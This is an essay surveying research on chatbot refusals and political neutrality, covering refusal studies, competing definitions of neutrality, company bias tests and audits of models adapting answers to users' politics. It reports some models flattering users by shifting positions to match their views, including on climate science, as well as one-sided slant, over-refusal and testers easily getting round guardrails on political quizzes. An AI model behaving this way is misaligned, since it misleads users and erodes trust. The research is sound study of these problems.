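Chatbots rarely refuse simple tasks on social and political subjects. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, collected 3,121 texts from Wikipedia on 421 topics, ranging from gun policy to subjects that censors in China often block. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each text, and also ran the texts through OpenAI's separate moderation filter. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. Repeating an encyclopedia text is about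 the simplest task a chatbot can be given on a topic, so these figures are best read as a minimum.

In August and September 2025, The Future of Free Speech sent eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests each, on subjects such as reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. Some requests were for arguments for a position, and others were for a Facebook post promoting it. Grok 4 accepted all 64, and the models from Meta and Mistral AI accepted 95 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 91 per cent, GPT-5 80 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 73 per cent.

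None of these six models refused to set out arguments, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 58 per cent of the Facebook posts requested, and GPT-5 wrote 68 per cent. The companies seem more nervous about advocacy that a user could publish than about the ideas. A user can turn the arguments into a post in a few minutes, so this is closer to an inconvenience than to suppression of a viewpoint. It would be more serious if a chatbot wrote posts for only one side.

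### Fewer refusals, more partial answers

When the think tank first tested chatbots in February 2024, they refused more than 40 per cent of the prompts and were often willing to argue only one side, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. By 2025 the acceptance rate had risen from 36 to 73 per cent for Anthropic, from 46 to 91 per cent for Google and from 71 to 80 per cent for OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the later test used more prompts and sent each only once, but the wording of the prompts is unlikely to explain changes as large as Google's and Anthropic's.

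Developers had set out to make their chatbots refuse less. Dai and colleagues recount that in February 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office, OpenAI announced that its moderation policies would prioritise "intellectual freedom". The timing raises the suspicion that the company was courting the new administration, although it also had a commercial reason to stop annoying customers with refusals. Dai and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. According to The Future of Free Speech, Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7 per cent in Llama 3.3 to below 2 per cent in Llama 4.

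Older safety tuning mostly taught a model to either answer a risky request or refuse it. OpenAI's "safe completions" approach, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical reaction might get the general principle and a warning but no quantities. This is usually better for the user than a flat refusal, and The Future of Free Speech welcomes it. But partial answers make restriction harder to measure, because they may count as acceptances even when they leave out what the user most needed.

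Refusals can also return without notice. Dai and colleagues repeated their test at regular intervals and found that GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills. The researchers could not establish the cause of either change, and OpenAI had announced neither.

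## What political neutrality can mean for a chatbot

A chatbot can answer every question and still favour one side, so a low refusal rate does not make it neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as "not favoring some political viewpoints over others", but people disagree about what counts as favouring a viewpoint. If asked whether the country should introduce a carbon tax, a chatbot could give several quite different replies, each neutral by somebody's standard.

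### Seven standards

| Standard | Reply to a question about a carbon tax | How a bad reply could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Taking no position | Explains the tax, or declines to discuss it, without recommending anything | It leaves out one side's best arguments |
| Presenting both sides | Sets out the case for and the case against | It gives a weak case the same standing as a strong one |
| Even-handedness | Writes equally good essays for a supporter and an opponent | Both essays contain false claims |
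| Accuracy | Reports the best evidence on emissions and prices, whichever side it helps | It picks true facts that all help one side |
| The same answer for everyone | Tells a trucker in Texas and a student in Vermont the same thing | Everyone gets the same slanted reply |
| Approval across parties | Gives an account that supporters and opponents both consider fair | It contains errors that neither side notices |
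| Matching public opinion | Backs the tax as often as the public does | Each user hears only one side |

Few people defend the last standard, matching the spread of public opinion. Researchers often give chatbots opinion surveys and compare the results with the public's answers, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that nobody argues that this spread is itself neutral. Matching it would be a good way to simulate a survey but a poor way to answer individual users. If 70 per cent of the public supported a carbon tax, the chatbot would recommend the tax to seven users in ten and recommend against it to the other three. The developer would also have to decide which country's opinion to match, and update the chatbot whenever the polls changed.

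Even-handedness is easier to defend, and checking for it can expose a slant between replies that might each look reasonable alone. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give an example from GPT-5.5. The model declined to write a blanket attack on "Islam or any religion" and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. Given the matching request about Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms.

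The comparison works only if the two requests mirror each other. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism, but the two subjects in a pair may have different records. Richard Nixon committed more misconduct in office than Jimmy Carter, for example, so a chatbot could write equally damning essays on their misconduct only by padding Carter's or leaving material out of Nixon's.

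### Where the standards conflict

A chatbot that refuses every political request takes no position, treats mirrored requests alike and gives everyone the same answer, but it is useless. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal well on safety, clarity and fairness, and badly on usefulness and on users' control over what they can learn. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes political standards, written by senior experts, that count refusing to argue a requested view as a failure of neutrality. Under those standards, a chatbot that writes a one-sided essay on request is still neutral.

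A chatbot that mirrors each user's views, like the imagined one in the tax-cut case, may seem fair to everyone while giving opposing groups opposite answers. Fisher and colleagues call this "reflective neutrality", after the way therapists repeat a client's thoughts back to them. The comparison is generous to the chatbot, which adds new arguments for the user's views instead of repeating them without endorsement, as a therapist does.

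One form of political neutrality is "uniform neutrality", written as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M is the model, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. The answer should be roughly the same whichever set the model receives. Taken literally, this would rule out some useful answers, since voters in different states need different registration deadlines. A more sensible rule would let the user's situation affect which facts are relevant but not how the chatbot weighs the evidence.

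OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* makes a similar distinction, promising that ChatGPT's personal settings adjust tone and style but "don't change the facts". A reply can still be slanted, because its emphasis can change without changing the facts. Even without personalization, the language of the question matters, as *Clash of Languages* (2026) found for 11 models.

A chatbot that presents both sides has to decide how much space to give each. If opinion on a carbon tax splits 70 to 30, a 300-word reply could give each side 150 words, or give the majority 210 and the minority 90. The proportional version shows the reader where the public stands, but it makes the minority's case look weaker regardless of its merits. Equal space seems better when a user wants to weigh arguments about values, and proportional space when the user wants to know who believes what.

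In its Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) has the chatbot divide attention among views according to each one's "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict, because a popular belief may have little evidence behind it.

### Which questions are settled

A chatbot that gives equal space to both sides on whether human activity is warming the planet creates false balance, or what Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". A reader who sees two cases of the same length may conclude that scientists are evenly divided, when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side. The chatbot should put accuracy ahead of presenting both sides when the two conflict, as they do here.

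Wikipedia has dealt with this problem for years through its "neutral point of view" rule. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit that compares Wikipedia with xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, turns the rule into an eight-point checklist. Under the checklist, a neutral article presents significant viewpoints in proportion, doesn't exaggerate fringe views, and doesn't state seriously contested claims as fact. The checklist is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which views are fringe and which claims are seriously contested.

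OpenAI decides when ChatGPT should be neutral, and its Model Spec gives examples. The chatbot should follow the evidence on factual questions, such as the shape of the Earth. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain the laws and the arguments without taking a stance. If asked whether slavery should be legal, it should say plainly that slavery is wrong. The Spec also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity. If asked for a one-word answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war, the chatbot should say yes.

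Most people would accept these examples, but other cases are harder. Fisher and colleagues turned the articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 opinion questions and decided that the right response was a direct answer. Of two models that are now old, GPT-4o answered directly 65 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69 per cent of the time and avoided the question another 17 per cent of the time. The researchers treated this as excessive caution. But the Declaration includes rights to medical care and paid holidays as well as freedom from slavery. American politicians still argue about whether the government should guarantee medical care, so a chatbot that set out both sides of that question was arguably right.

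Settled questions can also reopen. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the ban in May, citing new investigations into the virus's origin. A chatbot trained to dismiss the claim would have been harder to correct than a moderation rule.

A chatbot can avoid some of the difficulty by separating facts from values within one answer. It can state plainly that carbon emissions warm the planet, then give both sides on whether a tax is the right response. Many questions are harder to sort this way. Whether a carbon tax would cost jobs is a factual question, but economists' models may give different results. For such questions, the chatbot should describe the disagreement among experts, which may differ greatly from the one between parties.

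Developers' power to decide which questions are settled is more worrying than most refusals, because users may not realise that anyone has made that decision. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the questions they treat as settled and the evidence they rely on. OpenAI's examples are a start, but they cover only a handful of cases.

### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues let the people who disagree, rather than the developer, decide much of what counts as neutral. They define a reply as neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. The definition covers disputes about values, such as whether to have a carbon tax, but not purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

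Suppose that supporters and opponents of the tax rate four replies from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented.

| Reply | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Argues against the tax | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gives both cases | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Refuses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The refusal has the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' approval of a reply, but the method discards it because both groups prefer the reply that gives both cases. The other three replies form a Pareto frontier, meaning that moving from any one of them to another would please one group less. The method picks the reply on the frontier with the smallest gap, which here is the one that gives both cases.

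Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues, using prompts adapted from Reddit posts. Participants rated replies without knowing which model had produced them. On every issue, at least one reply won high approval from both sides. The most successful reply usually gave each side a short paragraph, then acknowledged the trade-offs in a sentence. On average, the two sides' approval of these balanced replies differed by less than 5 per cent. Participants' approval of them was less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of replies that argued for their own side. This suggests that a company can keep its users happy without flattering them, although people rating a few replies in a survey may behave differently from people choosing a chatbot for daily use.

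Because people on both sides rated the same replies, the design also gave a chatbot nothing to gain by telling each side what it wanted to hear. But the participants' ratings of approval, fairness and bias were so closely correlated that it's hard to tell whether people judged a reply to be fair or simply liked it. Approval ratings also cannot reveal a false statistic that both sides find plausible.

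People do not always judge fairness along party lines. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Partisan grievance is a poor explanation for the complaint, since Democrats also saw a slant that favours their own side.

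### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot can be completely neutral. Their first reason is that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so nobody can avoid taking some position on a political topic. A chatbot that gives a democrat and an authoritarian an equal hearing has sided with the democrat about how to conduct an argument. Even so, a football referee can be neutral between the teams while having a view on whether the match should have rules. Fisher and colleagues allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

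They add that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate view is a political position too. This is a good objection to a chatbot that always recommends a compromise, such as a very small carbon tax, but it does not apply to one that explains the case for each side and recommends nothing.

Their next premise is that staying silent favours the stronger side, much as a neutral bystander in a war often helps the stronger country. OpenAI's Spec contains the same argument, that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The premise is convincing for refusals, but much less so for a chatbot that explains every candidate's positions and won't say whom to vote for, because its explanations may help a little-known candidate most.

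Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Philosophers distinguish between neutral aims and neutral effects. For the American political philosopher John Rawls, a state has neutral aims if it does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one view of how to live over another. Its effects are neutral only if its actions cause no view to gain or lose support. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that Rawls thought neutral effects "undoubtedly impossible", because institutions such as schools inevitably influence what people believe.

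He was right, and the point applies to chatbots. Two equally careful cases for and against a carbon tax may move most readers toward the same side, because one case is stronger or less familiar. A developer who insisted on neutral effects would have to weaken the more persuasive case. Neutral aims are too weak a standard, because a company with no political intentions can still train a slanted model. A better standard is how the chatbot treats each side in its replies, which researchers can observe without knowing anyone's motives.

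The last premise is technical. Training text and human raters carry biases, and a model generates words probabilistically, so even one that is neutral on average may sometimes give a biased answer. This describes today's systems and does not prove that better ones are impossible. Occasional lapses in both directions are also a much smaller problem than systematic political slant.

The argument rules out perfect neutrality, but one chatbot can still be fairer than another. Fisher and colleagues agree, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it, including refusal, setting out all reasonable views, and the uniform and reflective approaches. Another is avoidance, in which the chatbot offers a related fact instead of an answer. If asked what share of the budget should go to schools, it might state the current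 share, though a user could take that as an endorsement.

Two of the other approximations to neutrality rely on disclosure. A chatbot can label a slanted reply, or its developer can publish a "political nutrition label" describing the whole system's slant. Disclosure helps people choose a chatbot, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can sway even users who know about its bias.

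The remaining approximation is diversity among chatbots, written Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k, which means that different models' answers to the same question should vary by more than some threshold k. This measure ignores how many people use each model. Ten chatbots with ten different outlooks would pass even if nearly everyone used the same one, so it is a poor guide to whether a few companies dominate what people read.

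### How OpenAI and Anthropic define it

Both companies published detailed definitions in late 2025, a few months after the White House called for "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. In October, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) listed five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully when the user did not ask for that, and refusing without a valid reason. OpenAI tests for these with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five wordings each, from angry liberal to angry conservative. The chatbot may match the user's tone, but its objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant".

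Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) set the goal of treating opposing views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Anthropic also wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Anthropic's main test compares a model's replies to two requests written from opposing perspectives. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

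OpenAI scores each reply against a written standard, so it can detect a slant in a single answer, but the result depends on the company's idea of objectivity. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the standard do not get perfect scores. Anthropic compares pairs of replies, which does not require anyone to decide what the right answer is but can miss a slant that both share, such as when two essays on immigration use the same party's vocabulary. Neither company scores accuracy separately in its bias test, although both require it elsewhere, so two persuasive essays with equally false statistics could score well.

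Both companies count refusals against a model, but it is still hard to tell neutrality from evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as Anthropic's grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Phan and colleagues try to solve this by scoring balance and helpfulness separately, so that a model that hedges everything scores well on balance but not on helpfulness, and the reverse is true of a model that adopts every user's framing.

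Anthropic's goals also conflict. It wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, but one of the character traits it has used in training is avoiding "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", and a persuasive essay is meant to alter people's views. This trait may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to set out arguments than to write Facebook posts promoting them.

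Anthropic's November post says the company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, changes this slightly to "rightly seen as fair", so a reputation for fairness is not enough unless Claude has earned it. Anthropic also admits there that its broader ethical aims for Claude are "not fully neutral", and says it will settle for value judgements that most of the people affected can live with. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, repeats the principle of equal depth and adds that three outside groups, including The Future of Free Speech, are reviewing how Anthropic's models handle free expression.

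These definitions cover only the companies' defaults, which businesses building on their models may override. OpenAI's Spec acknowledges that someone using a chatbot may not know that it has instructions to oppose affirmative action.

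## What tests of deployed chatbots find

Researchers have tested chatbots against most of these standards, and the results seem to conflict. In November 2025, Anthropic scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89 per cent for even-handedness. Seven months later, The Washington Post reported that GPT-5.5 made only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. The newer model may be more slanted, but the tests also measured different things. Anthropic mostly told models which side to argue and checked whether both sides got equal help, while The Post asked what the country should do and let the model choose which arguments to make.

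Researchers use six main instruments, and each has its own blind spots.

| Instrument | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice test | Makes the model agree or disagree with fixed statements | How the model answers when it can explain or qualify |
| Open questions scored for slant | Asks political questions and records whose arguments appear | False claims, and differences between users |
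| Mirrored prompts | Makes the same request from two opposing sides and compares the replies | A slant that both replies share |
| Ratings by partisans | Shows replies to supporters of both parties | Errors that neither side notices |
| Simulated users | Has a scripted user reveal some politics before asking | The effects of memory, search and real people's habits |
| Audits in real accounts | Sends questions through people's own accounts | Which layer of the product caused the result |

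### Questionnaires

Most academic audits have used forced-choice tests. The best known is the Political Compass, which has 62 statements with four possible answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place a respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Chatbots nearly always land on the libertarian left. According to Timoneda, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for 25 of the 26 models tested.

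A model's exact position on the test is less informative than it seems, because it depends partly on how the test is given. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models from Google and Alibaba 300 versions of the test, varying features such as the language, instructions, answer format and order of the options. Most models still leaned libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly influenced the scores. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before choosing also changed its position.

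Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of them moves that score by about 1.1 points on average, on a scale from −10 to +10. A model that picks answers at random will score at the centre on average. The smallest models may have scored near the centre because they barely responded to the content of the statements, so their scores don't show that they are politically moderate.

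Questionnaires also work badly on cautious chatbots, which may decline to choose. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes testing seven chatbots with political quizzes. Most had guardrails against taking sides, which the testers could easily get round except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A score obtained that way shows what a chatbot will say when someone insists on an answer, which may differ from what an ordinary user gets. Only Grok had changed noticeably as the politics of Washington shifted.

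Outside American politics, chatbots' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, questioned nine models about 24 issues, such as whether India or Pakistan is justified in the Kashmir dispute. The models nearly always took a side, but their stance stayed the same in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue when the researchers reworded the questions, added arguments or switched languages. Switching languages had the largest effect, and models tended to favour the country whose language the researchers used.

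### Opinions and votes

Even a stable questionnaire result may not predict how a model responds to a concrete proposal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this in Switzerland, where election candidates fill in a questionnaire called Smartvote. Its 75 questions include whether the country should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler put the questionnaire to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 federal referenda from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote yes or no on each.

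On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and less with parties further to the right. On the referenda, five of the eight models in the final comparison agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. These eight were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it leaned on the referenda.

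The models may be less moderate than their votes suggest. Each prompt included the referendum's title and date, and many of the results were old enough to be in the training text. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of 48 referenda, including 12 of the 13 closest. Political judgement alone is unlikely to produce that record, so the model may have remembered some of the results. Voting for remembered winners would make a model look centrist, because centrist parties are often on the winning side in Switzerland. The study is stronger evidence against relying on questionnaires than it is that chatbots are moderate.

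Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referenda and Mistral's model in 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. On a questionnaire with more conservative than progressive proposals, the same tendency to vote no would look left-wing. Mistral's model was also the least consistent across the four national languages, at 50 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-5.4.

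Barmettler had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the main comparison because it refused 98 per cent of the German questions. Leaving out such models makes chatbots as a group look more opinionated than they are.

### Short answers to open questions

Open questions are closer to ordinary use because the model can argue, hedge or decline. In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans judge anonymous replies side by side. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) puts the total at 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

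*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that supporters of both parties saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. They perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises unbiased answers. On average, people could not distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral ones.

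One reply, from an Alibaba model, said the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The reply did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. The question is mainly about values, so leaving out such considerations is a fair sign of slant. Ratings are less useful where the facts are clear, because a true statement may seem partisan. Hall accepts this limit and says some facts and principles may need to outweigh perceptions.

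The Washington Post used the same questions in June 2026 but scored the replies itself. A reporter recorded whether each reply contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper used the API with personalization off and told each model to write no more than 30 words. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model.

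| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Its answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer healthcare and abolishing the electoral college. Gemini presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers, and Claude in 57 per cent. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights that matched Elon Musk's public position.

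A two-sided answer on the death penalty can fit within the 30-word limit, as this 24-word example shows: "Supporters say it deters murder and delivers justice for victims' families. Opponents point to wrongful executions, high costs and unequal sentencing. States remain divided." Gemini gave a similar answer almost every time. The limit does force a model to either make one argument properly or only mention two. GPT-5.5 usually made one, but the limit cannot explain why it was nearly always left-leaning. With 300 words, the same model might have added the other side, so the 80 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary ChatGPT answers are one-sided.

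The companies objected to other parts of the test. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said most people do not use Claude this way. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because the consumer version of Claude runs with a system prompt that tells it to be politically neutral, and the Post replaced that prompt with its own instructions about length and style. In the 2025 study, simply telling the models to be neutral made their replies seem noticeably less slanted. The Post's figures may therefore better reflect what businesses get when they build on these models than what users of the companies' own apps see.

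Scoring answers by how many sides they present rewards false balance. When chatbots were asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Its answer therefore scores as more balanced than a flat no, though many people would call no the correct answer.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic tested chatbots for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Some asked for a persuasive essay, others for a story, a joke or an assessment of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94 per cent. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 per cent.

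Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. The Claude models also ran with its system prompt, which contains instructions on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic admits that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, and the gap between GPT-5 and Claude is small enough that the prompt might account for it. Two rivals still scored slightly higher than Claude, which suggests the test was not rigged in Claude's favor.

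Llama 4's low score depends partly on the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, Llama 4's result changed more than any other model's. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of essays even-handed when one was clearly better argued, and Claude did not. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85 per cent.

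The test also recorded whether a reply acknowledged the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, but only 46 per cent of the time, and Grok 4 did so 34 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score in the high nineties while most of its replies are one-sided, as long as it is equally one-sided for everyone. That is reasonable when users ask for a persuasive essay, but a high score is little guide to which side the model would take if a user let it choose, as the Post did.

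Anthropic repeats its evaluations before each launch, and in April 2026 it gave two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scores of 95 and 96 per cent. Because every recent Claude model scores about 95 per cent, the test can detect a sudden failure but can hardly show further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety report published on 1 September, devotes about two of its more than 200 pages to political bias. Its executive summary gives no results on political bias, so Anthropic seems to consider it a minor concern compared with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

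OpenAI tests its models for the five kinds of bias in its definition, using its GPT-5 thinking model to score each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It reports scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on angry ones, and angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. When bias appeared, the models most often stated an opinion as their own, covered one side more fully or repeated the user's charged language.

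OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. This figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If political questions make up 5 per cent of use, the low end of the range that Jonathan Nagler found, fewer than one in 500 replies to them would show any sign of bias.

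The Post's 80 per cent is about 400 times as high. Newer models, harder questions and the word limit probably explain some of the difference, and the grader may explain more. OpenAI doesn't say what score counts as a sign of bias. It used one of the tested models as the grader, with reference answers OpenAI had written. The estimate shows that this model rarely marks ChatGPT's answers as breaking OpenAI's rules. Outsiders cannot check the estimate without access to the traffic. The test also leaves out web search, which chatbots often need for questions about current politics.

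### Users with known politics

Timoneda tested whether chatbots give liberals and conservatives different answers, which none of these other tests can detect. In 7,500 conversations with six models, a scripted user chatted about a topic for several turns and gradually revealed a view on it, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts differed only in the user's views, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from those views. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and political identity, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers.

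The next table covers abortion. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if the model gives no view of its own, even if it explains both sides at length, so the table gives the share of answers that took a position. Scores run from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| Model | Took a position | What the answers said |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | From 8.4 for liberal users to 4.8 for strong conservatives |
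| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | Liberal for most users, but 0.1 for strong conservatives |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | Liberal for everyone, from 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | From 4.1 for liberal users to 0.1 for conservatives |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 0% | No positions |

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the chatbot should explain the arguments about euthanasia without taking a stance, and abortion is a very similar question. GPT-5.5 took a stance on abortion almost every time, even for users who had revealed nothing about themselves, where its average score was 6.8. Timoneda used the API, as the Post did, so the result may not hold for ChatGPT itself. But Timoneda used a different method with no word limit, which makes it harder to attribute the Post's finding about GPT-5.5 to its 30-word answers.

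Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Those positions were conservative in some cases and liberal in others, so this was not simple favouritism. But it was still unequal treatment, which neither group could notice because users don't see the replies that others get. Timoneda argues that developers' rules restrain what a model says more than whom it answers.

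Average scores hide these differences. If each answer without a position counts as a 5, the middle of the scale, every model except GPT-5.5 looks balanced on abortion. Gemma would look balanced because it never took a side, and DeepSeek because it seldom took one and gave liberals and conservatives opposite answers when it did. DeepSeek and Mistral also began agreeing with users before the final question, which a test that scored only the final answer would have missed. DeepSeek's replies to the user's last statement about abortion averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

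These findings are less certain for the models that seldom took a position. Claude's average rests on 65 answers, and statistical checks could not rule out that its answers only seemed to change with the user because it answered some users more often than others. The same checks support the finding that GPT-5.5 adapted to the user.

All six models readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which Timoneda included as a harmless comparison. Since the models can adapt to the user, their restraint on abortion probably comes from something the developers did. On settled questions, most models did not change their position to suit the user. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it, and four gave climate sceptics and believers almost identical answers. Gemma stuck to the science but avoided the question in about half of its answers to sceptics.

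Grok was the exception on climate change. It scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, and about a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. Grok was also the only model whose answers on gun control depended on what the user had said earlier about abortion.

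Timoneda had run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, which allowed a comparison with Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with liberals and conservatives alike, scoring 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with strong liberals, scoring between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still agreed with strong conservatives, scoring 0.8. The average over all answers, counting each one that took no position as a 5, moved only from 5.1 to 4.7.

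The change fits Elon Musk's stated aims for Grok, but nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended it. The comparison was not part of the registered plan and relies on a single AI judge. Outsiders can no longer query Grok 3, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had kept the old conversations. For that reason, it is one of the better pieces of evidence for the third premise of the Orwellian charge, that a few actors can change the answers unseen.

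### Real accounts

Timoneda simulated users with scripts that stated the user's views just before the question. Real users may have mentioned politics months earlier, or never. The Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton therefore recruited 160 ChatGPT users in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. They were in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to send questions about the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

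The extension asked each question twice with personalization on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers needed the repeats to separate the effect of personalization from that variation. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of whether it was personalized.

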